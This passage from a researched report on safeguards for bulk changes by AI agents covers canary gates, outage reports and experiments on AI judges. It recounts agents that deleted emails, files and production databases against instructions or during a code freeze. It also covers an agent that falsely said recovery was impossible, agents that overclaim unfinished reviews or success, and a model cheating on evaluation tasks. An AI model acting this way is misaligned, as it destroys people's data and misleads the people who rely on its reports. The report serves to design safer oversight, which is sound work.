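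Using timing alone, Gandalf would still wrongly implicate unrelated releases that went out in the same hour. It therefore also calculates the share of affected machines that received the release. In the published evaluation, it dropped a suspect if that share was below 80%. Li and colleagues credit this step with a 77% rise in precision. Gandalf then identifies the remaining suspect with the highest score as the cause. It also lowers the scores of older releases, so that a recurring fault doesn't count against a release that engineers have already fixed.

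The last step is to decide whether the damage is large enough to stop the release. A classifier, trained on past cases with feedback from the teams involved, returns "go" or "no-go" based on how many clusters, machines and customers the fault affects. The retailer would have to adapt this step, because twelve damaged addresses is a small number and what matters is the 1,188 that the agent would damage if it finished.

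Engineers can also change how much weight each fault type gets. For example, a team might lower the weight of timeouts, which are often noise, and raise the weight of an error that usually means a coding bug. In a test on releases from early 2019, removing the custom weights for new fault types reduced Gandalf's recall (the share of bad releases it stops) by 73.2% but barely changed its precision. Much of the gate's ability to catch faults therefore came from people who knew the system, and there is little such experience to draw on for a one-off bulk action.

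### A fast check and a slow one

Gandalf runs two analyses in parallel. The fast layer examines faults from one hour before to one hour after each deployment on each machine. It takes in new data every five minutes and reaches a decision in about five minutes. According to Li and colleagues, most catastrophic problems in Azure appear within the first hour. The slow layer examines a 30-day window with more complex methods, runs hourly and takes about three hours. Either layer can stop a release, and their decisions differ mainly when the slow layer has detected something the fast layer could not.

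In one case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to a network component. The upgrade script had missed one revision of the hardware, which left old firmware running with a new driver. Gandalf attributed the crashes to the right release, although many other updates were in progress on the same clusters.

The retailer could divide its signals in the same way, with the apartment-number check and label lookup in the fast layer, and deliveries and complaints in the slow one. But a late "no-go" is less useful to the retailer than to Microsoft, because by then the agent may have changed every record. It would still help if the retailer had kept the saved copy for all 30 days.

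### Gandalf's results and its recall figure

Li and colleagues report results separately for two kinds of release. *Data-plane* releases change the software on the machines that host customers' virtual machines. Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in these releases over a period that the paper describes as eight months but dates January to November 2018. Its precision, the share of its stops that were justified, was 92.4%. If the 155 failures are the justified stops, Gandalf also made about 13 unjustified stops.

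The paper also reports a recall of 100% for the data plane, by which it means that bad releases caused no high-impact incidents, so smaller faults that got through aren't counted. It also reports that Gandalf blocked 99.2% of bad releases before production, but that percentage includes only releases Gandalf flagged, so it can't show how many bad releases Gandalf missed.

*Control-plane* releases change the services that manage the platform. Gandalf judged more than 1,200 regional deployments of these, filed 39 incidents, of which 2 were false alarms, and missed 2 real problems. On the usual definitions:

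precision = 37 / 39 = 94.9%

recall = 37 / (37 + 2) = 94.9%

The paper reports the same precision but a recall of 99.8%. It gives no formula for the control-plane figure, and its explanation of the data-plane figure doesn't produce one. The number does match the share of all decisions that were not misses:

1 − 2 / 1,200 = 99.8%

That test is far easier to pass because most deployments are harmless. A gate that approved everything would miss all 39 real problems and still score about 97%. One incident might cover several regional deployments, which would change the count. But with two misses, a true recall of 99.8% would require about 1,000 justified stops among some 1,200 decisions, and the paper describes Gandalf as approving every deployment for which it filed no incident. About 95% is the better figure for recall, though it excludes any problem that nobody traced to a release.

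Both known misses came from poor evidence. In one, the logs were incomplete. In the other, the faulty component reported generic timeouts instead of specific errors.

### The release manager who bypassed a correct stop

One of the paper's cases concerns an update to the Compute Resource Provider, the service that handles customers' requests for computing capacity. During the first deployments in the canary regions, errors appeared in a different component, the Fabric Controller, and Gandalf returned "no-go". The update's team replied that, in its experience, such errors had nothing to do with its releases, and the release manager asked to bypass the stop. The rollout continued to the pilot regions.

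There Gandalf returned "no-go" again for the same reason. This time the team investigated further and found that its update was at fault. Engineers had deployed a fix before customers in the pilot regions reported problems.

Li and colleagues count this as a bad release that Gandalf prevented, since it never reached full production. But the fault affected customers in regions it would not have reached if the team had accepted the first verdict. The team had some reason to object, because Gandalf sometimes attributed faults to the wrong component, and most of its false alarms came in the early environments. The team changed its mind when the same result appeared in another place. For the retailer, getting an equivalent second result would mean changing another 4,000 addresses and losing about 120 apartment numbers. Reading ten of the rejected labels before overriding the gate would be much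 less harmful.

Lonkar recommends that a canary have an explicit stop condition, explicit authority to stop, and a record of exposure, metric values, alerts and the reason for any rollback. The Azure case suggests also recording the reason for each override, so that the next person who is told "those errors are unrelated" can check whether that was true last time.

At Microsoft, the outcome of such cases persuaded people to trust Gandalf, and many teams no longer let a rollout continue to the next region without its approval. Li and colleagues say that showing the evidence behind each decision was crucial to building that trust. Microsoft Azure later wrote on its blog that Gandalf had become the default baseline for all release validation in many of its services.

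### Counting incidents that never happened

When a gate stops a bad release, nobody learns how much harm the release would have done. Google's team considered measuring this directly by ignoring failures the service reported in a subset of evaluations, but decided the result would be unclear because too many other factors affect the size of an outage.

The team settled on *near-miss analysis*. It reads the reports on Google's large outages and looks for ones that the service could have prevented but didn't. If the cause was a missing feature, the team usually builds it. If the outage cost $10 million, the team credits the feature with $10 million. This is a sensible way to choose what to build next, but it doesn't count the bad changes that the gate stopped, and it assumes that the new feature would have prevented the outage.

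Davidovič and Beyer nevertheless conclude that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a written report. They add that groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more such outages. This is the closest any of these early accounts comes to a comparison group, but the evidence is weak because groups that adopt a canary service may also test more carefully or run simpler systems.

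Other companies' estimates have less evidence behind them. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich and Chamley report this figure in *Canary analysis* but don't explain how Waze arrived at it. When they wrote, Waze was still testing a release process that used Kayenta and then waited for an operator to confirm the result. They recommend either a manual step like this or running the analysis without letting it block anything, until the team trusts it enough to automate the decision.

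CloudKitchens, whose tiered checks appeared earlier, counts blocked releases instead. Dauginis and Chen report that it blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, or about 12 a day. They say only that many of these could have harmed users, so the figure isn't a count of prevented incidents. They also report that before the gate, the company released to three regions with an hour's pause between them, which made the first region a canary with a third of the traffic. Many bad releases still went unnoticed until they reached the last region.

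CloudKitchens also confirms a weakness of Kayenta's default test. It started with the same Mann–Whitney test and later added Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions such as failures out of total requests. Dauginis and Chen found that Fisher's test works much better on small data sets. The retailer also has a proportion from a small data set after 400 addresses.

Slack's *Deploy Safety*, published in October 2025, tracks hours of customer impact from incidents that Slack's own changes triggered. Such changes had accounted for 73% of the incidents that customers noticed. By January 2025, those hours had fallen 90% from their peak in early 2024, with the sharpest drop after Slack introduced automatic rollbacks.

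The same record shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The hours had already fallen in the program's first quarter, when the team had only told engineers about it. They then rose to their peak just as the first projects were delivering changes. Measuring from the worst quarter also exaggerates the improvement, because an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a better one regardless. Automatic rollback probably helped, since it shortens incidents directly, but the 90% can't be credited to it alone.

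Pinterest's case resembles a bulk action more closely than most because the same change repeats across a large fleet. In a 2019 talk, Pinterest presented automated canary analysis as its way of upgrading operating systems and language runtimes for hundreds of services on tens of thousands of machines. The abstract of *Enabling Invisible Infrastructure Upgrades with Automated Canary Analysis* (McKenna, 2019) promises less risk and more peace of mind for the teams involved but gives no results.

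### Why Meta worked on false alarms first

Meta's Service Health Checker compares changed machines with unchanged ones. If a check fails, most release processes roll the change back, while some pause and call an engineer. KL and colleagues state that the system prevents a significant number of incidents each year, but they do not publish a count. They also estimate each check's recall internally but publish no overall figure.

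Meta does publish the false positive rate, the 2.7% given earlier, and worked to reduce it because false alarms were the main burden of running the system. Engineers stopped investigating checks that failed too often, and some filed the paperwork to delete them. If Meta's figure is a share of failed checks, as its audit of 500 failures suggests, the comparable figure for Gandalf's data-plane releases is 7.6%. The two systems face different faults, so these figures don't show which is better.

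Meta tells real failures from false alarms by combining each verdict with what happened next, including whether engineers retried the same change after a rollback. This produces labels with little extra work, but a team that retries a bad release could make a justified stop look like a false alarm.

Meta also lets engineers specify which stages a check applies to, so that it doesn't run on a canary too small to give a meaningful result. The retailer could use this to skip the complaint check in its first stage. Meta's system runs the checks of other services that depend on the one being changed, because the most painful faults tend to cross from one service to another. For the address table, the retailer would run the label job's checks even though a different team owns them.

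KL and colleagues also found that most service owners never changed the default checks. Improving those defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks. A company that lets many agents make bulk changes should expect the same and focus on improving the gate's default checks.

### Gates that judge the change before it runs

Some gates estimate the risk of a change from its content instead of waiting for results. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model for Amazon's Prime Video, which freezes all deployments during live events even though only about 5% of code changes have caused incidents. On 2024 production data not used in training, the model had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788.

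If those figures held for 1,000 changes of which 50 were harmful, the model would flag about 39 of the harmful ones and 3 harmless ones. It would clear the other 958, of which about 11 would cause incidents. The incident rate among cleared changes would be about 1.1%, down from 5% without the model, which may be acceptable for a video service on an ordinary day but less so during a live event. The model would send flagged changes to a person instead of blocking them. These results are promising, but they come from a test on old data, and the researchers still had to try the model alongside real live events.

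Meta has deployed a gate for code changes that AI agents write. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate, RADAR, which determines whether a change can join the shared codebase without human review. One of the main sources of these changes is RACER, an agent that does large maintenance jobs such as removing unused code or moving many files to a new framework. Each kind of job has a *runbook*, a prepared prompt with instructions and limits.

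A runbook has to earn automatic landing. Over the past 60 days it must have caused no production incidents, had few of its changes reverted or rejected, and landed enough changes for the record to mean something. Each new change must then pass three layers:

- fixed rules, which exclude areas such as code that falls under financial-reporting law
- a model's risk score, which must be in the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record
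- a review by a language model, which must put every part of the change in a safe category, find no sign of risk and report confidence of at least 8 out of 10

A person can still reject an approved change during a set delay before it takes effect. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, and runbooks with good records get higher caps. This is a form of widening in stages, but each increase is based on weeks of results. The retailer's agent has never reformatted this table, so under RADAR's rules a person would review its work.

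RADAR also lets the changes from a fully specified transformation land without an AI review of each one, once reviewers have approved the transformation. Changes that a language model generates one by one all go through the risk score and the AI review. This supports the earlier advice to have the retailer's agent write one conversion program, because a person can review that program once instead of reading 39,600 separate decisions.

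RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that engineers reverted the landed changes a third as often as other changes, and that the landed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The paper doesn't present this as a causal estimate, and RADAR's selection of which changes to land could explain much of the gap.

In the paper's example of the risk score, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. Out of 100,000 changes with 100 incidents, the riskiest 10,000 would cause 60 and the other 90,000 would cause 40. The less risky group's incident rate would be about a thirteenth of the riskier group's before any gate reviewed the changes. RADAR selects more strictly than that and adds other exclusions. The totals also combine changes by people and agents, and count incidents against all reviewed changes,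 some of which may never have landed.

The record shows that a gate can let a very large number of selected changes through without a visible rise in incidents, but not how RADAR would do on riskier work or how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented on the same changes.

RADAR reads a proposed change, so it can't detect a fault that appears only in use. At Meta, a change RADAR approves must still pass the Service Health Checker on its way to production. The retailer likewise needs both the check in the spare column and the comparison with the control.

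## Incident reports on bulk changes that were widened too soon

Incident reports cover the changes that got past a company's gates, often with a minute-by-minute timeline, while companies' descriptions of their gates mostly cover the changes that were stopped. Some of the best-documented incidents are bulk actions by ordinary scripts rather than agents.

### Atlassian's first run passed because its input was different

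In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, had to delete an outdated app from the sites of customers who had installed it (Atlassian, 2022). A site holds all of one customer's Atlassian products. Engineers used an existing script that sent a list of identifiers to a deletion interface. The interface accepted the identifier of an app or of a whole site, and deleted either one without warning.

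The script first ran on 30 customer sites, where it removed only the app. It then ran on a list of 883 sites and deleted all of them entirely, affecting 775 customers. The team that requested the work had supplied identifiers for sites instead of apps. The list for the first 30 was made before this misunderstanding, so its identifiers were correct.

None of Atlassian's checks caught the mistake. Peer reviewers looked at which interface the script called and how, but nobody checked what the identifiers referred to. The test environment didn't contain those identifiers. Monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow, much as the retailer's database reported 400 successful writes.

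Thirty successes are also weaker evidence than they look. If the 30 had been a random sample of all the sites, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Among 883 sites, that allows about 84 bad deletions. The real failure rate was 100%. The limit didn't apply because the formula only works when both runs draw on the same list, and these runs used different ones. Running one program unchanged in every stage, as suggested earlier for the retailer, wouldn't have helped, since Atlassian ran the same script both times. The input has to stay the same too. The retailer's script shuffles one list at the start and cuts it into stages, which is safe unless a colleague supplies a new list of customer numbers for the second stage.

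A canary drawn from the list of 883 sites would have exposed the fault almost immediately. After ten deletions, all ten sites would have been gone while the untouched ones still loaded, and no statistical test would have been needed to see the difference. About 180 of the sites belonged to Atlassian itself, so if the script had started with those and then paused, no customer would have lost anything.

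Rollback was much slower than deletion. Atlassian could restore a single site from backup but had no process for restoring hundreds, and its first method, with about 70 steps, would have taken three weeks. A second method reused the old site identifiers, which removed over half of those steps. Some customers still waited up to 14 days. The retailer should therefore measure how long it takes to restore 400 addresses and keep each stage small enough to restore in an acceptable time.

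Atlassian immediately blocked bulk site deletions. It also committed to *soft deletes*, which hide data for a retention period before removing it, with a tested rollback plan and a staged rollout that begins on its own sites. By November 2022, Atlassian had reduced the number of services that could perform deletions and was preparing to delay site deletion.

### Google staged the code but not the data

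Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025 followed two changes, only one of which was released in stages. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the status page of a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report. The program that failed, Service Control, checks that requests to Google's cloud are authorized and within quota. On May 29 Google began releasing a new quota check region by region. No region showed a problem, because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, which had not happened yet.

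Two weeks later, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database. The database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them. Google doesn't give a number of affected items. Most regions began to recover within 40 minutes, and the slowest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The regional rollout was careful, but it tested the program before its new code was in use. The retailer could make the same mistake by updating its label program to read a new "unit" column and then counting two weeks of clean runs as evidence while the column was still empty. The gate should count how many canary items used the new code and hold if none did, because the clean runs are then no evidence that the new code works.

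If the policy change had gone to one region first, that region would have crashed within seconds while the others served as a control. Google now wants globally replicated data to spread in increments that leave enough time to validate it. It also intends to put every change to a critical program behind a *feature flag*, an off-by-default switch that engineers turn on gradually.

### A test inbox that was too small

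Some faults appear only at full scale. Willison (2026) quotes posts by Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, who had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The setup had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. On her real inbox, the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails without asking.

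Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent condenses its earlier conversation to make room for more, and that her instruction was lost as a result. A canary of 20 real emails would probably have passed too, because 20 emails wouldn't fill the agent's memory. An untouched control wouldn't have revealed a problem until the agent had lost the instruction.

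The retailer's third stage has 35,200 addresses, 88 times as many as its first. If one agent session works through all of them, the agent could forget a rule about apartment numbers partway through, and checking the first 400 would not reveal this. The retailer could start a new session with the same instructions for every 400 records, which would make the later batches much more like the canary. A single conversion program avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the agent's memory.

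The cause isn't certain. Yue says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and may have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* uses the word "reportedly" in its description of the case.

A developer gave a similar account of another agent in a Reddit post that is now gone. According to TechRadar's retelling, *'I broke something'*, Claude Code had 11 repair jobs and 10 went smoothly. The last required it to rebuild a test copy of the project that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the agent's clean-up script protected some linked folders but not the ones nested below them, and that it deleted 48,218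 live files in 103 seconds. The 10 successful repairs were poor evidence that the last job would be safe, because that job began with a mass deletion.

### Changes with no first stage

On February 20, 2026, an automated clean-up task at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, cut off about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers were using. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace the fault to a request that should have returned only the blocks awaiting deletion. The task sent the filter with an empty value, so the server returned all 4,306 customer blocks, and the task began deleting them.

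The task worked through the list gradually, so Cloudflare lost only a quarter of the blocks before an engineer found the task and shut it down. But as in GitHub's issue-labeling workflow, nothing checked the results between steps. At its average speed, the task would have finished the list in a little over three hours.

Comparing changed items with an untouched control group helps less with deletions than with edits. A block that a customer has asked to remove is supposed to go offline, so the deleted blocks would look worse than the control group even if the task had worked correctly. A more useful check compares the deletion list with the customers' requests. A task about to remove all 4,306 blocks would have failed that check before removing any. Cloudflare's tests missed the fault because they covered customers removing blocks but not a task acting without a customer's request.

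Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that the task was meant to replace a dangerous manual step. It was part of a program to make all of Cloudflare's configuration changes gradual, and Cloudflare deployed it before the safeguards for this system were ready. Cloudflare now plans to add a circuit breaker that stops deletions that are too fast or too broad, and snapshots that would let it restore customers' settings almost instantly.

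An AI agent caused a similar loss six days later. The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (published as alexeyondata), and Fortune (2026) also covered it. He was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a *state file* listing the ones it manages. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

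While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed his live course platform. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The command deleted the whole platform, including the automatic backups and 2.5 years of student work. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff restored the database 24 hours later from a copy that he couldn't see.

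Grigorev accepted the agent's reasoning, which was sound for the state file he thought it was using. To catch the mistake, he would have needed to see the list of resources about to be deleted. A gate could have compared that list with the duplicates identified a few minutes earlier and blocked the deletion of anything else. The agent had also given him good advice at the start, when it recommended keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but he declined in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

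Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. He reviews every plan and carries out every deletion himself, keeps backups outside Terraform, and restores a copy of the database every night to prove that it works.

Some bulk actions can't be run in stages. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* relays the founder's account of how a coding agent at the startup PocketOS erased a storage volume and its backups with one call to the hosting company's interface, which asked for no confirmation. A single call like this can't stop after 1% of the data, so protection has to come from the interface, for example through soft deletes, or from denying the agent permission to make the call.

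### What the agents reported about the damage

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a service for building and running apps, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, investor Jason Lemkin's business. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that this happened during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed. SaaStr had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. It lost 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. Unknown to SaaStr, development and production shared one database, so the agent had no separate copy to try changes on first.

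The agent then falsely claimed that recovery was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Such a false claim can do more harm than the deletion, because a person who believes it may stop trying to restore the data. Before the first stage, a gate should test whether rollback works.

Replit's chief executive promised separate development and production databases, a staging environment and one-click restoration. Replit now documents the two kinds of database separately.

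Other agents gave accurate accounts of the harm. When Grigorev asked where the database was, his agent told him it had been deleted. The agent that erased the 48,218 files raised the alarm itself. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the law professor William Baude came back from lunch to a note from Claude admitting that it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a set of lecture notes, and that they were still missing. He recovered the files through Dropbox.

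These cases don't show a general pattern of agents hiding the damage they do. The Replit case does show that an agent's account can be wrong on a point that affects the next decision, and only experiments can measure how often that happens. Even an honest account comes too late to replace a gate, because each of these agents admitted the damage only after doing it.

### How much a faster stop would have saved

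Three of the companies published enough detail to compare how quickly the damage happened with how quickly it was detected. The last column assumes that the change proceeded at a steady pace and that someone stopped it at the first sign of trouble.

| Incident | How long the change ran | First sign of trouble | Items an immediate stop would have spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, 2022 | 23 minutes, until it finished | A customer's support ticket after 8 minutes | About 580 of 883 sites |
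| Cloudflare, 2026 | 50 minutes, until an engineer stopped it | Failures on Cloudflare's own website after 17 minutes | About 730 of 1,100 blocks |
| Google, 2025 | Seconds, until it reached every region | Engineers investigating within 2 minutes | None |

The assumption is optimistic, because Atlassian took 67 minutes to connect the first ticket to the script, which by then had been finished for almost an hour. A pause after the first ten deletions would have spared 873 sites without anyone having to diagnose the problem quickly.

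The fault can also cut off the signals that the gate relies on. Atlassian's normal contact form required a valid site address, so most customers whose sites had been deleted couldn't use it. A gate that counted tickets from that form might have recorded fewer complaints from the deleted sites than from the untouched ones. Google's outage also took down its public status service and the monitoring that some customers ran on Google Cloud. The retailer should keep its gate, its logs and the saved copy on a system that the agent's change can't reach.

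Yue was watching the agent but couldn't stop it from her phone. The screenshot Willison describes shows her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept deleting. She eventually ran to the computer. SaaStr's code freeze was also only an instruction to the agent. A hold should remove the agent's access, for example by revoking its database password, so that it takes effect whether or not the agent reads the message.

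None of these people had a verdict on whether to continue, unlike the Azure release manager who overrode Gandalf. The engineer running Atlassian's script could have stopped after ten sites, and Grigorev could have refused the destroy command, but both had reason to think the work was going well.

### Why these reports can't give a failure rate

Nobody publishes an incident report when the second batch goes as well as the first, so Atlassian's case doesn't show how often a successful canary misleads. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without an attacker, but whether that is a high rate depends on how many actions agents carried out over the same period. Cyera also sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, one well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and in Atlassian's, 30 clean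 results were followed by 883 bad ones.

The reports also rely on hindsight. Google states that a feature flag would have caught its fault in staging, but that is true only if the tests there had included a policy with blank fields. Google's regional rollout had passed because nothing triggered the faulty code. It's just as easy to design the right check for Atlassian now that the cause is known. Some checks need less hindsight. An engineer who had never imagined a mix-up of identifiers could still have opened a few customer sites after the first deletions to see whether they worked.

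Even careful incident reports contain errors. Cloudflare says its outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its own timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours and 7 minutes. Reports of incidents involving AI agents are even less reliable, since most come from one affected person and a few screenshots.

The remedies are mostly plans the companies drew up soon after the incident, when they had strong reasons to promise improvement. They are sensible but untested in these reports. Cloudflare's outage is a reason for caution, because the company deleted its customers' addresses while carrying out the remedy for earlier failures.

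## Experiments on agents, second models and people as judges

Unlike incident reports, experiments can show how often an agent misjudges its own work or a reviewer approves something harmful, because the researchers know the right answer. Whoever judges the retailer's first stage can make two errors: promoting the reformatting although apartment numbers are missing, or holding it although it did no harm. No published experiment seems to show the same canary results to an agent, a second model and a person and count both errors for each. The closest experiments test whether these judges can recognize faulty code, false reports and dangerous commands.

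### Agents checking their own work

Evidence from 2023 suggested that models should not grade themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to correct their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled, and some answers got worse.

Results from 2025 are mixed on whether models can correct their own errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' written reasoning and found that a range of models corrected them within the same response. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reported a "blind spot", in which models correct an error that comes from outside but miss the identical error in their own output.

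*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the conflict. The study compared how ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated actions placed at different points in a conversation. In the baseline, a user's message presented a code patch or tool action for the model to assess. In the other formats, the model had just produced the action itself and rated it in the same response or in its next one.

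The researchers scored the ratings by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a better rating than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a fresh context. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch in the response after it wrote the patch, and to 0.89 when it did both in the same response. Ratings of incorrect patches rose more than ratings of correct ones, so the bias mostly favors promoting bad work. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code's comments.

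Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference by itself, as did giving it more room to reason. GPT-5 could separate its good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly in a fresh context, so Huang and colleagues' pessimism about models' ability to judge their own work looks outdated for this task. GPT-5 judged its patches less accurately when it was asked in the conversation where it had written them.

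The retailer can avoid that by asking for the verdict in a new session, with the old and new addresses pasted in for review. But the same model may still misread the second address line the same way and approve the mistake.

Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was weak or absent when models judged stored examples that someone else had produced. A company that tests its agent on such examples will probably overrate it as a judge of its own work. Damaging 3% of a copied table, as suggested earlier, is a good test of a program like Kayenta, but an agent may be better at detecting damage someone else caused than damage it caused itself.

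### Agents reporting on unfinished work

An agent's verdict is also worth little if the agent hasn't looked at the evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, for 1,140 runs in total. One job resembled a promotion decision, because the agent had to inspect a payments service and give a go or no-go on releasing it. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. The researchers used the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened, and counted a whole file as read if even one line unique to it appeared there.

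Even by that generous measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. That is 622 misleading reports in 1,140 runs, or 55%.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but a gate can hold the action when an agent admits this.

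More capable models were no more likely to disclose gaps. When the researchers required agents to split the work among *subagents*, helper agents that each take part of a job, the agents covered more files. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete didn't disclose the gap.

These rates come from jobs made deliberately demanding because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. Four hundred short addresses are much easier to read, so the retailer should expect fewer gaps. It can still use the researchers' method and log which records the agent's tools returned. If the agent read 150 records, the gate should count 150, even if the agent reported 400. The log should cover whole records, because 17.8% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines.

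Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with a database, using data from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which a program checks whether the agent changed the booking or issued the refund. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. In 616 of these failures, the agent told the customer that it had completed the action. In 753 it admitted that it couldn't, and the rest were ambiguous. Agents therefore claimed success in 45% of the failures that ended with a clear statement.

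The rate of false success claims varied widely by model and setting. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, did so in 79%. In the telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim, compared with nearly half in the airline and retail tasks. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but Advani warns that the evidence comes from one setting and 15 cases.

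The false claims in both studies were about work the agents hadn't done. But the retailer's agent did everything it reported, and all 400 writes took effect. An agent could be honest in both experiments and still recommend promotion in the retailer's case, because it doesn't know that apartment numbers matter.

An agent can also produce a good result by exploiting the test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left out the tasks where the model cheated, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers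 none of the three a robust measurement.

Passing a promotion gate means little until someone has decided which ways of passing count. The earlier advice to compare every corrected address with the saved copy is one such decision.

### Second models as graders

A second model hasn't done the work it is judging, so the bias Khullar and colleagues measured shouldn't apply to it, but it may still favor the agent. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognize its own text and linked that ability to a preference for its own text.

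Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for a gate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or family. This happens because the judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

The same study found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, a bias that would make a gate block sound stages. However, *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that weaker judges recognized correct answers almost as often as stronger ones and were mainly worse at rejecting wrong ones. It isn't clear whether a cheap judge would wrongly block or wrongly approve a bulk action, so the retailer should test one on both good and damaged records before relying on it.

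Adding more judges helps less than the count suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two answers and measured how often they went wrong on the same items. With n judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation among the ten judges was 0.21, so together they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one of the test sets, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote of three judges with 92% accuracy and independent errors would be right about 98% of the time, whereas the measured accuracy was 93.3%, barely better than one judge alone.

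Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among Google's three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of the three frontier judges.

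*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested whether decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automated judge, make errors independently of language models. The two made many of the same errors, even with the vendors' more expensive versions.

These judges compared answers or graded work against a rubric, so the exact correlations won't carry over to address records. But there is no obvious reason to expect less correlated errors there. If three models agree that the retailer's canary looks fine, the retailer should treat that as only slightly stronger evidence than one model's approval.

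### Judges that read the agent's account

A judge that relies on the agent's own description of its work can be misled by how confident the agent sounds. Advani gave five models the customer-service transcripts and asked whether the agent had completed the task. He tried five prompts, including a checklist and step-by-step review. No combination of model and prompt scored an AUROC above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing statements such as "your refund has been processed" whether or not they were true.

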